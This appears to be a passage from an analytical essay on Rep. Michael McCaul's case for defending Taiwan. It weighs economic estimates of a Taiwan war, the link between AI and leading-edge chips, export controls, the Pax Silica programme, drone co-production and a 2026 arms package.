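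The consulting firm McKinsey wrote the 2022 report for SIA, which kept it confidential. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year. It assumed that factories that use chips would cut output in line with the drop in chip supply. In its model of a war, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other goods that use chips. The model also includes a financial shock about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

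Some of these assumptions make the losses look too large. Bloomberg Economics thought a war might last only a few months and that a blockade would probably end well within a year. Other assumptions have the opposite effect, since the model leaves out Chinese bans on mineral exports and any use of nuclear weapons. It also puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic chips at 62 percent, far below McCaul's 90 percent. The gap probably reflects a different definition of "cutting-edge", but a higher share would mean a bigger loss. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped.

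McCaul's talk of a global depression is therefore defensible for a war between the United States and China, which on these figures would do more damage than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the pandemic. The claim is less certain for a chip shortage alone. His figures of 50 and 60 percent for the share of trade passing through the Taiwan Strait were less accurate. Bloomberg Economics put the share at just over a fifth of maritime trade in 2022. Almost half of the world's container ships used the strait that year, which may be where his number came from.

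In every row of the table, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does. That contradicts McCaul's claim in 2023 that China would come out dominant "either way". By June 2024 he was making a better argument from the same facts, asking WFAA's viewers whether the reward would be worth the risk to Xi if Xi inherited a bombarded island, a hostile population and no chips.

### The case that chips are no reason to defend Taiwan

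The prospect of ruined fabs can also be used to argue against defending Taiwan. McCallion (2022) made this case in October 2022 in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, a paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy. He argued that the fabs would be a "hollow prize" because China could not replace their foreign inputs. McCaul conceded most of this point in his remarks 19 months later.

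McCallion reasoned that the loss of chips would at most deter Beijing until it could make its own, and would not stop it if it was willing to fight the United States for unification. Pham and Scholten are more hopeful. They argue that China is deterred from attacking because it cannot easily escape its dependence on the whole production network behind TSMC. But Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* warned that Xi might go ahead despite expecting severe consequences if he thought the consequences of doing nothing would be worse. McCaul's policy addresses this risk better than the silicon shield does, since he wants weapons that could make an invasion fail, not just make it more damaging to China.

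McCallion also argued that a war with China would be "exponentially costlier" than any chip shortage. The economic estimates don't support the word "exponentially". He cited a 2016 study by RAND, a research organisation, which estimated that a year of severe war would cost the United States 5 to 10 percent of GDP, less than the 11 percent in the industry report for losing the chips alone. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the United States about twice as much as a blockade. McCallion is right that war would be worse, but mainly because it would cut off the chips too, kill people and risk nuclear escalation. None of these figures counts the deaths or the nuclear risk.

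McCaul replies that he wants to prevent the war. In Taipei he said his job was to make sure Congress never had to decide whether to fight one. McCallion answers that deterrence includes a threat to fight, which the United States may have to carry out. Whether the threat is worthwhile then depends on how much it reduces the chance of an attack. As a rough guide, take the blockade figure of 3.2 percent as the American loss if the United States stays out, and 6.6 percent as the loss if it fights. On economic grounds alone, a commitment to fight is worthwhile only if it makes an attack less than half as likely. If fabs were destroyed, the loss from staying out would be greater and a smaller reduction in risk would be enough, while American casualties would mean a larger reduction was needed. McCaul mostly asks for arming Taiwan without promising to fight, which would be worthwhile with a smaller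 reduction than a commitment to fight would need.

The most serious objection to McCaul's view is McCallion's warning that a military build-up could persuade Beijing to attack before its chances got worse. McCaul believes the reverse, that "when you project weakness, you invite aggression", and he blames the American withdrawal from Afghanistan for encouraging Russia to invade Ukraine. But a build-up is most dangerous after the United States has promised weapons and before it has delivered them. In May 2024 Taiwan was still waiting for nearly $20 billion worth of weapons, and McCaul told the New York Times that the American defence industry was "overloaded". He was saying publicly that the United States would probably lose now and that Taiwan would be stronger later. China had not attacked by December 2026, which is mild evidence against McCallion's fear but doesn't settle the matter, since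 Bloomberg Economics thought Beijing probably still considered an all-out attack too risky.

McCallion recommended easing tensions, avoiding high-level official visits and using the time to build fabs in the United States and allied countries. McCaul agrees about the fabs, but the two disagree about trips like McCaul's and about whether chips are relevant to defending Taiwan. McCaul also has a reason for defending Taiwan that does not depend on chips. He told Blinken in 2022 that Chinese control of the island would give Beijing a base in the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines, and cut the United States off from its allies. McCallion, whose paper is about semiconductors, does not refute that argument.

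## AI chips and the August 2026 visit

In May 2023, a month after his first trip to Taipei, McCaul told Fox News at the Milken Institute's Global Conference that the United States had to win a technology race with China as it had won the space race. The race covered AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, and he thought whoever mastered quantum computing first would rule the world. He called TSMC the "crown jewel" of advanced chipmaking and said it would be bad if China owned or broke it.

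McCaul did not explain how the parts of the race depend on one another. Much of the interview was about American technology that ends up in Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles. He wanted to ban exports to whole Chinese sectors, including AI, because China can rename a blacklisted company overnight.

McCaul gave AI much more weight a year later. In remarks to his House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2024, he compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He said AI would determine whether the United States remained the leading superpower or China eclipsed it. He also said the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had reported in 2023 that China was using commercial AI to prepare its military for a war over Taiwan.

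McCaul used that example to argue for his ENFORCE Act, a bill to let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI systems as well as chips. In the example, AI is a threat to Taiwan, whereas at Milken he had presented Taiwan's chipmaker as an asset in the AI race. He did not tell the committee that American AI would suffer if Taiwan fell.

In July 2026, McCaul led House members in a closed-door war game on cyberattacks against American infrastructure. They considered what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

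### From computing power to deterrence

An argument for defending Taiwan for the sake of American AI would run roughly like this:

1. AI will decide which country is the leading power.
2. Building and running the best AI takes enormous computing power, and so a steady supply of leading-edge chips.
3. Most of those chips come from Taiwan.
4. A Chinese attack would cut off the supply.
5. The American lead in AI therefore depends on deterring an attack.

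McCaul has said outright that AI will decide the balance of power, and he has repeated the 90 percent figure and his warning about an invasion for years. He has said less about computing. As chairman he called AI chips "the heart of U.S. national security" because they could "supercharge weapons and state surveillance" in China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports*). In April 2026 he spoke of "high-end chips driving the AI revolution" (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). He does not explain in either statement how far a shortage of chips would set AI back.

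A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, was more explicit, telling McCaul's committee in January that a lack of advanced chips was the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. The witness was defending export controls, but the same reasoning suggests that losing TSMC would hold the United States back too.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, came closer to the full argument when he testified to the House Oversight Committee in September 2025. He thought AI was on course to reach human level by 2029, according to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*. He said a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a global depression because Beijing would cut off the chip supply. He also feared that America could invent human-level AI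 but China would put it into factories and get the growth. The remedies Defense One reported were a second CHIPS Act and tighter limits on chip sales to China. Hammond did not ask for more weapons for Taiwan, so he too left out the step to deterrence. McCaul's policies imply that step, but he doesn't state it in any of these remarks.

The argument works better for future AI than for existing AI. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, American data centres would keep running the chips they have, and American companies have far more AI chips than Chinese companies do. The American lead would shrink as developers ran short of chips for larger models and China's own fabs kept making less advanced ones. TSMC's Arizona site would help only a little as long as some of its AI chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

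### Keeping the chips from China and for America

McCaul supports export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips that TSMC makes for American designers, and deterrence, which is supposed to keep those chips coming to the United States.

McCaul tends to mention the policies side by side without connecting them. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that in 2023 he called for export controls to be updated for AI and, at a separate Washington Post event, warned against relying too much on Taiwan's chips because China could blockade the island. In *An Exciting New Middle East*, an email to constituents, he described himself in one sentence as the author of the CHIPS for America Act and a champion of export controls.

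The licensing bill he promoted in April 2026 illustrates the first policy. It would make refusal the default for requests to export sensitive technology. It would also require the Commerce Department to report to Congress on several chip regulations, including the "foundry rule", which limits the advanced chips that contract manufacturers such as TSMC may make for Chinese customers.

The policies can also work against each other. The silicon shield protects Taiwan only if China needs the island's chips. The more thoroughly export controls cut China off from AI chips, the less its AI industry would lose if the fabs stopped, while American AI companies would lose their main supplier. This gives some support to McCaul's 2023 claim that China would end up ahead even if it only broke the fabs. Defense One went further, suggesting that Beijing might accept a depression in return for a lasting advantage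 in AI. But if China couldn't run the captured fabs, its advantage would have to come from American losses. The advantage would also be limited to AI, since Bloomberg Economics estimates that the Chinese economy as a whole would lose more than the American one.

McCaul could reply that export controls help deter China directly, because a Chinese military with worse AI is less likely to win a war over Taiwan. His use of the commission's report in 2024 suggests he thinks so. But this argument requires the controls to work, and in April 2026 he complained that foreign companies were selling Chinese firms the same chipmaking tools that American companies are not allowed to sell them.

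### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's own programme for securing AI supply chains, Pax Silica, joins allied countries in American-led supply chains for critical minerals and AI technology. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was the only witness at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing on it on February 24, 2026, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. New India Abroad reported that Helberg called the defining question "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible". His question comes close to stating the link between AI and chips that McCaul usually leaves unexplained.

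McCaul asked Helberg about the programme's goals and praised his work, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Michael McCaul Discusses AI Supply Chain Security*, a computer-generated summary of McCaul's press release. McCaul also linked economic alliances with diplomatic strength. Helberg spoke about better logistics and partnerships with countries such as Japan, South Korea and India.

Taiwan is central to the supply chain but was not a founding member of the coalition. Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Taiwan instead endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with Washington the next month, according to *SEMICON Taiwan 2026 & U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) by FAPA, a Taiwanese American advocacy group. In a recorded speech to a chip trade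 show in Taipei in September 2026, Helberg called the two sides "partners" but added that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". McCaul has made the same case for onshoring since 2020.

The two men differ more on exports. Helberg has defended the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. McCaul told a Homeland Security Committee hearing that he saw no way to justify any American company selling China "military-grade AI technology", Kharon reported. His wording does not specify which Nvidia chips count as military-grade.

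### The third visit to Taipei

McCaul returned to Taipei in August 2026 as the committee's chairman emeritus, a few months from retirement. On August 4 he gave the keynote speech at the Ketagalan Forum, an Indo-Pacific security conference that Taiwan's foreign ministry hosts. He had recently visited Ukraine, where the use of drones against Russia had impressed him. He told the forum that the United States and Taiwan could create a "hornet's nest" to deter China by making drones together, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. congressman backs Taiwan drone partnership to deter China*.

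Later that day President Lai gave him the Order of Brilliant Star with Grand Cordon for his support of Taiwan. In his acceptance remarks McCaul called drones "paramount to Taiwan's survival" and cybersecurity as important as missiles, according to *President Lai confers decoration on US House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Emeritus* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026). He also recalled that General Douglas MacArthur had called the island an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" in 1950, a reason to defend Taiwan that is unrelated to chips.

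McCaul recalled China's intimidation during his earlier visits. The Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Returns from Bold Visit to Taiwan* (2026) wrongly said that China held war games throughout his 2024 visit and then sanctioned him. The exercise had ended before he landed, and the sanctions date from 2023.

McCaul wants drones with no Chinese parts, made through supply chains that Taiwanese officials call "non-red". Taiwan's Cabinet had proposed spending NT$210 billion ($6.5 billion) on domestically developed drones. McCaul visited Shield AI, an American drone company operating in Taiwan, and the Industrial Technology Research Institute. His office said the institute was the first organisation outside the United States to certify that its drones had no parts made in China. According to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. congressman upbeat about Taiwan-U.S. drone partnership* (2026), he was "very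 optimistic" about joint production because demand for such drones was growing and Taiwanese manufacturers could meet American security requirements.

Joint production would give the United States another supply chain that runs through Taiwan. FAPA reported that a Shield AI representative put Taiwan's share of the materials and components in the company's aircraft at 16 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, and thought it could soon reach 25 percent. That gives American companies another reason to care what happens to the island, just as McCaul is trying to reduce their dependence on its chips. But a blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting drone parts as well as chips. It would also keep out imported parts, so Taiwan would have to fight with the drones and components it had stockpiled.

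Money is another difficulty. In May, the legislature cut NT$470 billion, more than a third, from the NT$1.25 trillion special defence budget the Cabinet wanted. FAPA said the cuts were believed to include money for developing weapons jointly with the United States, the kind of cooperation McCaul had come to promote. McCaul still congratulated Taiwan on passing the budget, and after meeting members of both main parties he said they seemed "very solidified" on arms purchases and drones.

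### The place of chips in his remarks

At a lunch, McCaul and Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung discussed Taiwan's recent investments in the semiconductor and technology industries in Texas. Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim told McCaul how Taiwan was building AI into its defence technology.

McCaul mentioned TSMC by name in an interview with TaiwanPlus, an English-language broadcaster. In the interview, *US Rep. Michael McCaul Talks Arms Sales, Taiwan's Defense*, Tuan, Chang and Wong asked which Taiwan issues had the most support in Congress. McCaul named democratic values and the island's technology, then said that as a Texan he was proud that TSMC's founder had worked for Texas Instruments. He moved on to a trade agreement between Texas and Taiwan, without repeating the 90 percent figure or the phrase "own or break".

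There is little evidence that drones have replaced chips in McCaul's case for Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's report quotes only parts of the forum speech, so he may have said something about chips that went unreported. His hosts in Taipei also have little need to hear that TSMC is important. In 2023, too, he barely mentioned chips to President Tsai and made the "own or break" argument on American television, to viewers who might wonder why Taiwan was their problem.

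McCaul used to recommend mainly missiles, sea mines and submarines, but after his trip to Ukraine he put drones first. He told TaiwanPlus that the annual defence bill before Congress would authorise $1 billion to produce advanced drones jointly with Taiwan and the Philippines.

### The $14 billion arms package

McCaul still wanted the larger weapons. At the ceremony he said he was confident that Trump would soon send Congress a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, on top of the $11.1 billion package from December 2025. The earlier package included rocket launchers, anti-tank missiles and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). The new one includes air-defence missiles and would be the largest US arms sale to Taiwan, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026).

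McCaul insisted that American policy does not let relations with China "tie up" arms sales to Taiwan, and cited President Reagan's position that Washington does not consult Beijing about the sales. But Trump had already linked the two in an interview aired shortly after he met Xi in May, when he called the arms package a "very good negotiating chip".

McCaul told TaiwanPlus that the sales and the talks were "two very separate things" and that Congress keeps the president in check. Congress has little power to do so here, because it can stop a sale much more easily than it can make a president propose one. Senior members of the House and Senate committees usually review a foreign military sale informally before the administration formally notifies Congress. The sale then goes ahead unless both chambers vote to block it. When TaiwanPlus asked whether the package would arrive before Trump and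 Xi met again in September, McCaul said that only Trump could answer.

The week before Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, Beijing was believed to have warned Washington that it would call off the summit if the U.S. arms sale to Taiwan went ahead. Two days after the meeting, the timing of the sale was still uncertain. Analysts thought Washington might wait because the two leaders were due to meet twice more that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026).

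The delay damages McCaul's policy because Taiwan gets its air-defence missiles later and Xi may learn that he can hold up a sale by threatening to cancel a meeting. McCaul had told TaiwanPlus that deterrence was like getting inside Xi's head and convincing him that an attack would come "at a high price". Xi is harder to convince when a president treats the weapons as something to trade.

McCaul discussed AI chips, and Nvidia in particular, on ABC's "This Week" on November 29. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence believed might be a Chinese asset. Huang disputes that she was one. Nvidia's board reinstated him after Trump intervened, and said it was confident that he posed no national security risk. ABC News' *'I don't think it was'* (2026) reports that McCaul disagreed and accused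 Huang of "borderline espionage". McCaul called Trump's intervention unprecedented but thought he understood the motive, because "the AI industry drives the economy".
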